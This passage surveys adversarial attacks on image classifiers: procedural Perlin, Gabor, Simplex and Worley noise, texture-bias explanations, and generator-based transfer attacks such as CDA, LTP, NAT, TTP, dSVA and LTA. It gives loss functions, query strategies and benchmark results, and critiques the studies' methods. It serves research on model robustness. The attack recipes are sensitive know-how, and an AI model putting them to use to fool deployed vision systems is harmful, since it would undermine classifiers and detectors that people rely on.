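The horizontal weight is $s(0.5) = 0.5$, so the blend is a plain average, which is 0.375 for the first two corners and 0.125 for the other two. The vertical weight is $s(0.25) = 0.10352$, which gives a noise value of $0.375 - 0.10352 \times 0.25 = 0.34912$. The sine of $2\pi \times 36 \times 0.34912$ is about −0.42, and scaling that to a budget of 16 darkens the pixel by about 7 of the 255 steps. A change of only 1/36, or 0.028, in the noise value takes the pixel through a full cycle from light to dark and back, which is why the bands lie so close together.

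### Gabor noise

Gabor noise is a sum of small wave packets. One packet, the Gabor kernel, is a regular wave that fades out with distance from its centre:

$$g = \exp\left(-\pi\sigma^2 r^2\right)\,\cos\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the distance of the point $(x,y)$ from the centre, and $u = x\cos\omega + y\sin\omega$ is its position along the direction in which the wave runs. The exponential is a Gaussian window whose size depends on $\sigma$. (In the formula as written, a larger $\sigma$ makes the window narrower.) The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance from one crest to the next, and $\omega$ is the direction of the wave. The program scatters random points $(x_i, y_i)$ over the image, centres a packet on each one and adds them up:

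$$S(x,y) = \frac{1}{\xi}\sum_{n=1}^{\xi}\sum_i g\left(x-x_i,\, y-y_i;\, \sigma, \lambda, \omega + \tfrac{n\pi}{\xi}\right).$$

The fourth parameter, $\xi$, is the number of directions in which the ripples run. With $\xi = 1$ they all run the same way, and with $\xi = 12$ the texture looks nearly the same from every angle. A last step evens out the contrast so that no part of the image has faint ripples.

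### A thousand patterns on five networks

In the 2018 study, Co and colleagues drew 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns with random parameters and added each one to the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. As a control, they used 10,000 random noise patterns that moved every pixel value up or down by the full 16. This is the strongest random noise possible within this limit, so any advantage of the textures must come from their structure.

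They measure universal evasion, the share of all images that a network misclassifies when one fixed pattern is added, including images it would have misclassified anyway. Later papers compare their results with the figures for one Perlin pattern. Subtracting each network's error rate on unmodified images from those figures shows how much the pattern increased the error rate.

| Network | Error on clean images | Universal evasion | Increase |
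|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 57.3 points |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 51.5 points |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 50.9 points |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 38.1 points |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 25.8 points |

Ensemble adversarial training means fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples made from several other networks. It reduced the damage from these textures by about a third, even though the training examples all came from gradient-based attacks. The fine-tuned network was more vulnerable to coarse patterns than to fine ones, and Co and colleagues suspect this is because gradient-based attacks had exposed it mostly to fine ones.

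The full results for Inception v3 show how much the patterns differ.

| Universal evasion on Inception v3 | Random noise | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest pattern | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| 25th percentile | 26.8% | 39.9% | 47.2% |
| Median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| 75th percentile | 27.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Strongest pattern | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

Random noise barely raises the error above the clean 22.3%, and its effect is about the same across all 10,000 samples. A typical Perlin pattern raises the error by 35 points, but the weakest raise it no more than random noise does.

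The 2019 Gabor study confirms the effect using the fooling rate, which counts changed labels and so excludes errors the model already makes on unaltered images. With a budget of 12, the median Gabor pattern changed 55.5% of labels on VGG-19, 46.8% on ResNet-50 and 34.9% on Inception v3, compared with 21.0%, 25.8% and 13.2% for random noise. The effect varied widely between images. On VGG-19, a quarter of the images changed label under at least 90% of the patterns, and another quarter under at most 18.4%.

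The patterns also affect networks that locate objects. Co and colleagues attacked YOLO v3, which draws a labelled box around each object it detects. Three-quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors. On the "person" class, the network more often missed people than detected people who weren't there.

A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, is a partial defence. Retraining Inception v3 with this filter applied to its input lowered average evasion by 13 to 17 points for Perlin noise and 7 to 11 for Gabor noise.

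### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, tried two more textures from computer graphics. Simplex noise is a relative of Perlin noise that, in two dimensions, divides the plane into triangles instead of squares. Each corner adds its own bump,

$$\max(0,\, r^2 - d^2)^4 \cdot (\text{gradient} \cdot \text{offset}),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the corner and $r^2$ is usually 0.5 or 0.6. A corner further away than $r$ adds nothing. The texture takes fewer multiplications than Perlin noise and has no visible preferred direction. Worley noise works differently. The program scatters a number of points over the image and shades each pixel by its distance to the nearest one, which produces a pattern of cells.

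They fixed the settings in advance and sent the networks no queries. They measured evasion on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a perturbation budget of 0.0465 on a 0–1 scale, or about 12 of 255 steps.

| Network | Simplex noise (four-dimensional version) | Worley noise (100 points) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Inception v3 | 50.7% | 63.4% |
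| NAS, a network designed by automated search | 36.2% | 41.8% |

On CIFAR-10 the order reversed, and both attacks were much weaker. Simplex noise reached 39.0% on ResNet-50 and Worley noise 37.0%. On SENet, a network that learns how much weight to give each of its channels, they reached 21.9% and 20.2%. (For two of the CIFAR-10 networks the reported Simplex rates are identical to four digits, which looks like a copying error.)

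Yan and colleagues conclude that their textures beat earlier procedural noise, but they tested Perlin noise at only one period and one sine frequency. Evasion rates for Perlin patterns in the 2018 study ranged from 26.4% to 73.2% on Inception v3, so one setting isn't enough to rank the two families. The comparison with transfer attacks is also weak. PGD examples prepared on Inception v3 reached only 29.2% evasion on VGG-19, which is about that network's ordinary error rate in the 2018 study. Either those examples did almost nothing or the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

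Smoothing filters gave no protection on ImageNet in their tests, contrary to the 2018 result. This is probably because their tests used pretrained ImageNet networks without retraining them, while the earlier study retrained its network with the filter in place.

### Drawing blind and choosing by query

An attacker who picks a pattern at random without testing it needs nothing from the victim network, but can't tell how well the pattern will work. On Inception v3, the fair estimate for such a blind Perlin attack is the median, 57.7%. The well-known 73.2% equals the best result among the 1,000 patterns on that network, so finding that pattern required the network's labels for 5,000 images under each of the 1,000 patterns, or five million labels.

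The other four figures for the same pattern depend less directly on selection. Evasion rates on different networks correlate at 0.80 or more, so a pattern picked on one network tends to work well on the rest. An attacker could therefore rank patterns on a public surrogate, a transfer attack that needs no gradients. In the Gabor study, the ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 changed 69.7% to 71.4% of its labels, about 15 points above the median pattern. The same ten were 4 to 7 points above the median on ResNet-50 and only 3 to 5 points above it on Inception v3.

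An attacker can also improve the pattern directly by querying the victim. The pattern has only four parameters, few enough for Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. The method models statistically how success depends on the parameters, tries the setting with the highest expected improvement, and updates the model with the result. Co and colleagues used it to find one Perlin pattern for Inception v3 from a small sample of images, then tested the pattern on their usual 5,000 images. With a sample of 50 images, the pattern evaded the network on 78.0% of the sample and 71.4% of the test images. With 500 images, the figures were 75.0% and 72.9%. The gap at 50 images is consistent with the search partly fitting quirks of the sample.

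This search settled within 100 "queries", but each one tested a pattern on the entire sample, so even with 50 images it could take 5,000 predictions from the network. It is also unclear how much the optimisation improves on random sampling. The 98th percentile of random Perlin patterns was 70.2%, and the best of 50 random draws should score about the same, provided the sample is large enough to rank the patterns reliably.

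Bayesian optimisation helps much more when the attacker can choose a new pattern for every image. Here the network had to return its probabilities, not just a label, and the success rate excluded images it already misclassified. With at most 100 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 91.6% of images, and a successful attack took 7 queries on average. Random draws matched that success rate but needed about 36 queries. A rival attack that estimates gradients from queries succeeded on 36.7% of images with the same limit and 96.9% with a limit of 10,000. Raising the limit for Perlin noise from 100 to 1,000 queries increased its success rate by only 1.2 points, so there seem to be some images on which no Perlin pattern works.

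The published numbers therefore describe quite different attackers.

| Result | Network | Budget | What the attacker needs from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.7%, median Perlin pattern | Inception v3 | 16 | nothing |
| 63.4%, Worley pattern with 100 points | Inception v3 | 12 | nothing |
| 71.4%, Perlin pattern found by Bayesian optimisation | Inception v3 | 16 | labels for many patterns on 50 images |
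| 73.2%, best of 1,000 Perlin patterns | Inception v3 | 16 | labels for 1,000 patterns on 5,000 images |
| 98.3%, best of 1,000 Perlin patterns for each image | VGG-19 | 16 | up to 1,000 labels per image |

Yan and colleagues' tests of different settings slightly qualify the Worley result. On ImageNet, the step size affected how well Simplex noise worked, and an attacker with no network to experiment on would have to guess the right step size.

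### Do the networks mistake the noise for a texture?

An obvious explanation for all this is that networks recognise objects by their surfaces, so adding a surface pattern should mislead them. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and classifiers pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People tended to answer "cat" and the networks "elephant", as *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) recounts.

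The wrong labels only partly support the idea that networks mistake the noise for a real texture. If they did, one pattern should send most images to the class with that texture. The strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3 fits this explanation, since it sent 37.8% of the images it fooled to "window screen". Perlin patterns also often produced "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain". But another Gabor pattern was almost as strong, and its most common wrong label, "quilt", accounted for just 6.0% of the images it fooled. For about 90% of Gabor patterns, the most common wrong label covered at most 9% of images. Most patterns apparently disrupt recognition without resembling anything in particular.

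Co and colleagues also doubt the explanation because a preference for texture doesn't explain why such faint changes to it are enough to fool a network. They add that the noise also works on YOLO v3, which has to locate objects as well as name them. This second argument is less convincing, since a detector could also locate objects by their texture.

The most direct test used networks trained to ignore texture. In *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) compared ResNet-50 networks that Geirhos's group had trained on either ordinary ImageNet or Stylized-ImageNet. In Stylized-ImageNet, a style-transfer program replaces the surface of every object with an unrelated texture. Co's team computed universal perturbations from each network's gradients, with a budget of 10. The ordinary network mislabelled 92.5% of images and the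 shape-trained one 92.4%, so learning shapes gave no protection from an attacker with access to the weights.

The result was different when the perturbations were moved between networks. The ordinary network's perturbation gave an error of 48.3% on the shape-trained network, which already mislabels 39.8% of clean images, so it added fewer than 9 points. The shape-trained network's perturbation added about 33 points to the ordinary network's error. Training on different textures seems to change which patterns work rather than whether any do. A fixed pattern cannot adapt to the network it attacks, so the transfer result is the more relevant one for procedural noise, and the texture explanation could still be partly right. Running the 1,000 Perlin patterns on the shape-trained network would test that explanation properly, but this study used only optimised perturbations.

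For other kinds of noise, however, *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks usually become less robust to noisy images as they rely more on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the premise that these networks favour texture.

### Texture associations and the texture of objects

Hoak and colleagues wanted to know whether texture explains natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently get wrong. They started from a collection described by Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *On Synthetic Texture Datasets*, who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of thousands of pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped", "scaly" and "woven". They showed these to ImageNet classifiers and computed a texture association value for every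 pair of a texture $i$ and an object class $j$:

$$\mathrm{TAV}_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1 - TH_i)\; PO_{ij}\,(1 - OH_j).$$

$PT_{ij}$ is the share of pictures of texture $i$ that the network labels as class $j$, and $PO_{ij}$ is the share of all pictures given label $j$ that show texture $i$. The entropy $TH_i$ measures how widely the labels given to texture $i$ are spread, and $OH_j$ measures how widely the textures given label $j$ are spread. Both entropies have to run from 0 to 1, or the factors could turn negative. The value is high only if pictures of the texture mostly get that label and pictures with that label mostly show the texture, as with grids and window screens.

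To find the texture in a photograph, they compared the network's output probabilities with the 56 rows of this table and picked the closest row. Human judges, choosing among four textures, agreed with the result 61% of the time; random guessing would have agreed 25% of the time. More than 90% of the natural adversarial examples had a texture other than the most common one for their true class. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

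That conclusion is too strong, because the method infers the texture from the network's own output. If a network mistakes a snake for a honeycomb, its output resembles what it produces for honeycomb textures, so the method will tend to identify a honeycomb texture whatever caused the mistake. With 56 textures to choose from, even a random choice would usually miss the expected one.

A simpler finding avoids this circularity. The network labelled more than 25,000 of the texture pictures as some object with over 96% confidence, so texture alone can produce a confident answer. But those textures filled the whole image at full contrast, while procedural noise is added to a photograph that still shows the object and changes each pixel value by at most 16 steps. Hoak and colleagues leave universal and other crafted perturbations to future work.

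Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, looked at the texture of the image under attack instead. Their measure, object texture intensity, needs no classifier under attack:

$$\mathrm{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{CHW}\,\left\| \mathrm{object}(x) \odot (f * x) \right\|_1.$$

Here $f$ is the Sobel filter, which responds to edges, and $\mathrm{object}(x)$ is a mask that equals 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere. On ImageNet, they did use a separate network to draw the mask. The measure adds up the edge strength inside the object and divides by $CHW$, the number of values in the image, so small or smooth objects score low.

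Liang and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by this score and ran six transfer attacks with a budget of 10/255. Attacks on the lowest-scoring tenth succeeded 13.39 percentage points more often than attacks on images in general. They suggest that a strong natural texture helps an image withstand the fine texture of a perturbation. This would fit the uneven damage in the Gabor study, but they did not test procedural noise.

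The object's size may matter more than its texture, since its area alone generally predicted success better than the texture intensity of the whole image did. The success rate also counts any wrong final label, and small, faint objects are harder to classify even without an attack, so ordinary errors may account for some of the 13 points. The score describes images, so it can't show whether a classifier relies on texture.

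Co and colleagues favour an explanation based on the network's early layers over one based on recognising textures. In networks trained on photographs, these layers learn small filters that look like Gabor kernels and blobs of colour. Noise made of similar shapes would activate many of these filters at once, all over the image, and disturb every later layer. This would also explain why one pattern leads to so many different wrong labels.

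*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect something similar. A convolution can change the strength and position of a regular wave but not its wavelength or direction. A stack of purely linear convolutional layers therefore strengthens or weakens each wave separately, and the input change with the largest effect is a single wave, or Fourier basis function. Real networks are not linear, so the proof doesn't cover them, but it does show that convolution itself can cause sensitivity to regular patterns, whatever textures the training images contain.

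## 2019–2026: generators trained to fool unseen models and domains

Researchers judged the first generators mainly by how well they fooled the classifier used to train them. They also tested whether the attacks transferred to other networks, and Baluja and Fischer's mostly did not. From 2019, the main goal was to fool networks that the attacker had never seen, including networks trained for other tasks, and the training classifier served as a stand-in for them.

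Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, write the goal as

$$f_t(G(x_t)) \neq f_t(x_t) \quad \text{with} \quad \|G(x_t) - x_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $f_t$ is the victim, $x_t$ is an image from the victim's domain, and $G$ is a generator trained without access to either. In the experiments on cross-domain transfer, the attacker knows only ImageNet, while the victims classify images by categories such as house numbers, bird species or aircraft models. Cross-model transfer is the easier case, in which the victim has the same task as the surrogate but a different architecture.

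Most of these methods keep GAP's training loop with its frozen classifier, and differ mainly in the loss and in the choice of surrogate.

### Scoring the change instead of the result

The ordinary cross-entropy loss depends only on the classifier's scores for the altered image. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, subtracted the scores for the clean image first. Let $a_k$ be the raw score of class $k$ for the clean image and $a'_k$ its score for the altered one. Their cross-domain attack, CDA, trains the generator to maximise the relativistic loss

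$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}.$$

The label $y$ can be the surrogate's own prediction for the clean image, so the training images need no labels.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a clean image the scores 8, 2 and 1, which correspond to a 99.7% probability for the first class. Before training, the generator barely changes these scores. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the first score is then $0.997 - 1$, or about −0.003, so the generator learns almost nothing from the images on which the classifier is most confident. The relativistic loss subtracts the clean image's scores from the altered image's scores before applying the softmax. All three differences start near zero, so the first class gets a probability of about 1/3 and the gradient is about −0.67. With 1,000 classes, it would be about −0.999.

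Naseer and colleagues tested the relativistic loss by training generators on a collection of paintings, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The loss raised the fooling rate on four other ImageNet networks by 7 to 9 points, for example from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121. They attribute the improvement partly to a "contrastive" signal that doesn't depend on the kind of image, but stronger gradients alone could explain it.

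The attacker in that test had a network trained on ImageNet but none of its photographs. A stricter test replaced that surrogate network with ChexNet, which diagnoses chest X-rays. The victims were still ImageNet classifiers, and the perturbation budget was 10.

| Images used to train the generator | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise) | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
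| Chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

Only the X-ray generator was trained without ordinary pictures or a network trained on them, and it beat plain noise by about 4 points on two of the three victim models. Generators trained on paintings and comics did much better. Even so, the best of these generators is not clearly better than a pattern drawn from a formula, which requires no network. The median Gabor texture of 2019 changed more labels on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, though at a slightly larger budget of 12.

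### Attacking the middle of the network

A classifier's last layer is specific to its own classes, which is a drawback if the victim model has different ones. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) compared the average feature maps of several ImageNet classifiers and found them most alike in the first layers. It therefore trained its generator to raise the activations of only the surrogate's first layer.

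Two later methods settled on a layer in the middle. LTP, which Krishna Kanth Nakka and Mathieu Salzmann introduced in 2021, trains its generator to push the features of the altered image $x'$ away from those of the clean image $x$. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, give the quantity it maximises as

$$\left\| f_l(x) - f_l(x') \right\|_2^2,$$

where $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$ of the surrogate. BIA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead minimises the cosine similarity

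$$\frac{f_l(x) \cdot f_l(x')}{\|f_l(x)\|\,\|f_l(x')\|}.$$

LTP's loss rewards an attack for scaling up all the features equally, whereas BIA's rewards only a change in their pattern. For example, if an attack doubles every feature, turning (3, 4) into (6, 8), the squared distance used by LTP rises from 0 to 25, but the cosine similarity used by BIA stays at 1.

Neither loss uses labels. BIA trains for one pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, against an ImageNet classifier such as VGG-16 or DenseNet-169. It has two optional additions for unfamiliar domains. One randomly changes the brightness and contrast of the training images, because domains differ in these (pixel values vary about twice as much in ImageNet as in the house-number photographs). The other averages all the layer's feature maps into one and uses the result to weight the parts of the image with strong features more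 heavily.

Computing the loss at a middle layer made attacks much more effective across domains. Nakka and Alahi attacked nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, using generators trained against VGG-16 with a budget of 10. The classifiers averaged 90.8% accuracy on clean images. BIA and LTP, which use middle-layer losses, reduced this to 50.9% and 50.1%, while CDA, which uses a relativistic loss on the classifier's output, reduced it only to 70.7%. GAP, the 2017 method, reduced it to 69.8% with an ordinary loss, so the relativistic loss brought no benefit in this test.

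### One channel at a time

Nakka and Alahi also looked at which features LTP disturbs. The layer they examined has 512 channels, each the response of one learned filter across the image. One channel changed a great deal, a handful moderately, and about 424 hardly at all. The most affected channels all responded to circular textures, and the altered images contained circular textures whatever the original picture showed.

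The squared distance makes such concentration easy, since one channel that changes by 10 adds as much to the loss as 100 channels that change by 1. But that can't be the whole explanation, because BIA's images show much the same circles.

Their method, NAT, gives each generator a single channel $j$ to disturb:

$$\max_{G_j} \left\| f_l^{\,j}(x) - f_l^{\,j}(G_j(x)) \right\|_2^2.$$

They first trained 512 generators, one for each channel of a VGG-16 layer, on about 3% of the ImageNet training set. Each generator took 15 minutes to train. They then ranked the generators by how well they fooled a second network, DenseNet-121, and trained the best 40 on the full set. Training needs no labels. They tested the results on 41 ImageNet networks with a budget of 10.

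| Method | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2% | 16.0% | 27.2% |
| CDA | 60.9% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| BIA | 64.8% | 18.9% | 32.7% |
| LTP | 71.5% | 15.5% | 35.4% |
| NAT, top-ranked generator | 84.0% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| NAT, any of 10 generators | 93.9% | 44.9% | 74.1% |
| NAT, any of 40 generators | 96.2% | 53.5% | 79.1% |

The single-generator row is the fair comparison, because the older methods got only one attempt each, and it shows a clear gain. The last two rows count an image as fooled if any attempt works. To benefit from this, an attacker would need to see the victim model's outputs to know which attempt worked, or be in a position where failed attempts have no consequences. The second network was helpful but not essential, since the 40-attempt results fell by less than 2 points when VGG-16 itself ranked the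 generators.

Progress also appears slower in the table than in the papers' own comparisons. GAP comes within 6 points of BIA on convolutional networks and is slightly ahead of LTP on transformers.

### Aiming at a chosen class

Targeted attacks are especially hard to transfer between networks. A loss based on the target label pushes the image across the surrogate's boundary for that class, but that boundary lies elsewhere in other networks. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) presents TTP, which instead makes the surrogate's outputs for altered images resemble its outputs for real images of the target class.

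Each training step pairs a batch of altered images with a batch of target-class images. Let $p_i$ be the surrogate's output for the $i$-th altered image, turned into probabilities by a softmax, and $q_i$ the same for the $i$-th target image. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, taken in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j \left( p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + q_{ij}\log\frac{q_{ij}}{p_{ij}} \right).$$

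A second term repeats this for rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images, so that the target-class features survive such changes. A third term compares similarities within a batch to make the altered images and their copies resemble one another about as much as real pictures of the target class do.

Naseer and colleagues trained each generator on 50,000 random ImageNet pictures and 1,300 pictures of its target class. The loss doesn't use class boundaries, so the surrogate can be a network trained without labels. They describe the method as independent of labels, which is slightly overstated because someone still has to know which pictures show the target class. With a VGG-19 surrogate, TTP made a wide ResNet classify 32.6% of images as the target class, compared with 8.4% for CDA and 2.0% for the best iterative attack in the comparison.

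### Transformers trained without labels as surrogates

Most of these generators learned from convolutional surrogates and did poorly on vision transformers. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used two transformers as surrogates, both trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. DINO learned to produce similar features for different views of the same picture, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. DINO's features mostly capture overall shape, while MAE's capture local texture.

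A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes a "query" and a "key" vector for each. It compares queries with keys to decide how much each patch should influence the others. The method, dSVA, lowers the cosine similarity between clean and altered images for DINO's keys and MAE's queries in the second-to-last layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\cos\!\big(S_D \odot K(x),\; S_D \odot K(x')\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\cos\!\big(S_M \odot Q(x),\; S_M \odot Q(x')\big).$$

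$K$ stands for DINO's keys and $Q$ for MAE's queries. The maps $S_D$ and $S_M$ come from each transformer's attention weights and emphasise the patches it relies on most. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and trained the generator on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, again without labels.

They report fooling rates at a budget of 10 for each victim. Averaging these rates by type of victim helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the surrogate.

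| Attack | Surrogate | Six convolutional networks | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | DenseNet-169 | 85.9% | 41.0% |
| CDA | transformer trained with labels | 84.7% | 63.6% |
| BIA | transformer trained with labels | 34.5% | 13.2% |
| ATT, an iterative attack | transformer trained with labels | 51.7% | 53.0% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7% | 63.6% |

Against transformers, dSVA and CDA's 2019 loss perform about equally well when both use a transformer surrogate. The improvement over convolutional surrogates therefore seems to come from the architecture rather than from training without labels. Self-supervised features do seem to make the feature-based approach work on transformer surrogates, since BIA's loss is nearly ineffective with a transformer trained on labels. dSVA outperforms CDA on convolutional victims and on six adversarially trained networks, where it averaged 73.3%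 and CDA 61.1%.

### Learning from combined gradients, and searching a latent space

Training against one surrogate can overfit the attack to that model. In 2017, Mopuri and colleagues improved transfer by training NAG against several classifiers at once. Hodes, Blose and Kane (2025), in *Exploiting feature-rich image locations for adversarial attacks on image classifiers*, apply this idea to what they call the "box-agnostic scenario", where the attacker knows the input image but nothing about the victim model, not even its outputs. By the usual definitions, this is a transfer attack with several surrogates.

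Multi-Targeted Gradient Training uses an encoder-decoder, a network that compresses an image and then expands it back to full size. The network learns from the combined gradients of several pretrained classifiers with different architectures, and an order-based loss gives most weight to the pixels that matter most in those gradients. It is meant to learn to find regions rich in features that any classifier would use. The method was tested on networks left out of training, which is the right way to check whether it generalizes like this.

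Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, also use a generative network, but they don't train one. They take the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose encoder turns an image into a compact latent code and whose decoder turns the code back into pixels. Both stay frozen. The attack, LTA, encodes the picture and then adjusts its code $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

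$$-\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[L\big(f(t(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),\, y\big)\right] + \lambda_\varepsilon\,\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max\!\big(0,\; |\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon\big).$$

The first term raises the surrogate's loss on randomly resized and cropped copies $t$ of the decoded image. The second penalises pixels that change by more than $\varepsilon$. Every ten steps, a small blur smooths the change to the code.

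A trained generator handles each new image in one pass, without the surrogate. LTA needs no training images, but it needs the surrogate, the autoencoder and the image's label during each attack. It runs 150 steps with four random copies each, for a total of 600 passes through the surrogate per image.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA had an average success rate of 86.5% across four transformers, compared with 72.8% for the best competing method tested. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which favours smooth, low-frequency changes that are more likely to work across architectures.

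The nominal budget of 16/255 is misleading, however, because the penalty discourages larger changes but doesn't prevent them, and the reported image quality implies that they are common. If every pixel value changed by 16 steps, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image difference, would be 24.0 decibels, and smaller changes would give a higher figure. LTA's images average 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of nearly 20 steps. Encoding and decoding a picture without attacking it causes a typical change of about 13 steps. Part of LTA's lead may therefore come from changing the image more than attacks with a strict limit can.

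### Generators against iterative attacks

In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They ran more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with $\varepsilon = 16/255$ and, by default, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The averages below are attack success rates grouped by type of victim model, excluding ResNet-50.

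| Attack | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% |
| CDA | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% |
| dSVA | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% |
| ADA | 82.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% |
| FAP | 59.4% | 26.9% | 36.8% |
| DiffAttack | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| MI-FGSM (iterative) | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| MEF (iterative) | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
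| OPS (iterative) | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

Wang and colleagues class the attacks in the first seven rows as generation-based. GE-AdvGAN edits the gradients used to train its generator, ADA is designed to shift the surrogate's attention away from the object, and FAP focuses on the frequencies that matter most across models. DiffAttack is closer to LTA because it alters the latent code of a pretrained diffusion model one image at a time. Among the iterative attacks, MI-FGSM adds momentum to repeated gradient-sign steps, MEF searches for perturbations that still work when slightly changed, and OPS combines many random transformations with random perturbations.

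LTP is the strongest generator, averaging 75.1% across all 13 models, including the surrogate. Only five of the nearly one hundred iterative attacks did better. CDA averaged 69.6%, which beats most of the iterative attacks, and dSVA ranks near the middle at 58.5%. The other four generators averaged between 42.9% and 52.2%, less than the 52.7% of VMI-FGSM, a fairly simple refinement of MI-FGSM. The best iterative attack, OPS, does no better than LTP on convolutional networks but does much better on transformers and defences.

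Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks across categories, since many of them can be combined. The attacks also use different surrogate models. dSVA takes its features from two transformers by design, while GE-AdvGAN and ADA do worse on ResNet-50 than on the other convolutional networks, which suggests that neither was trained against it. Success rates also leave out computing time, which favours trained generators when there are many images to attack.

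The average over defences combines very different results. LTP succeeded on 97.3% of images against a denoising network and 41.1% against an adversarially trained one. Plain repeated gradient-sign steps, which barely transfer, scored 39.7% against the adversarially trained network, and none of the seven attacks exceeded 46%. Success counts any wrong label, so most of the roughly 40% scored by LTP and the gradient-sign steps is probably the network's ordinary error.

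Results for the same method also vary widely between studies. LTP fooled a Swin transformer on 94.1% of images here, but on only 17.9% in Nakka and Alahi's test, which used a VGG-16 surrogate and a budget of 10. LTP's measured success against transformers therefore depends heavily on the set-up.

Generators have lost their early lead in targeted attacks. In the benchmark, TTP averaged 29.9%, and M3D, a later generator trained against two surrogates, averaged 46.8%. L2T, an iterative attack that learns which image transformations to apply, reached 56.6% with 300 steps per image. LTA came out a month after the benchmark, but it reached only 86.5% on the same four transformer types, compared with 94.8% for OPS, which Shaar and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

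### Whether people notice

Some generative attacks, called unrestricted attacks, drop the limit on pixel changes and rely on the generative model to keep the picture looking natural. Researchers often describe the results as imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim with 346 participants, who each rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack would pass if the average ratings of real and altered pictures could be shown to differ by no more than 0.2.

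They tested three attacks that use diffusion models and three that recolour parts of the image, all aimed at an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | Type | Real pictures | Altered pictures | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 8.1% |
| ACA | diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 42.8% |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 45.2% |
| SemanticAdv | colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 14.2% |
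| cAdv | colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 30.8% |
| NCF | colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 92.2% |

No attack came close to passing. Even AdvPP had a gap of 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance, and it seldom fooled the classifier. Automatic quality scores ranked NCF best overall, but people found its pictures the easiest to spot, so the scores could not replace human judges.

The attacks probably looked worse in this study than they would in practice, because participants knew that they were looking for modifications and a hardened classifier may require larger changes. A much smaller study by Shaar and colleagues offers weak evidence of the second effect. Its eight participants judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's pictures to be originals, compared with 91.5% of clean pictures.

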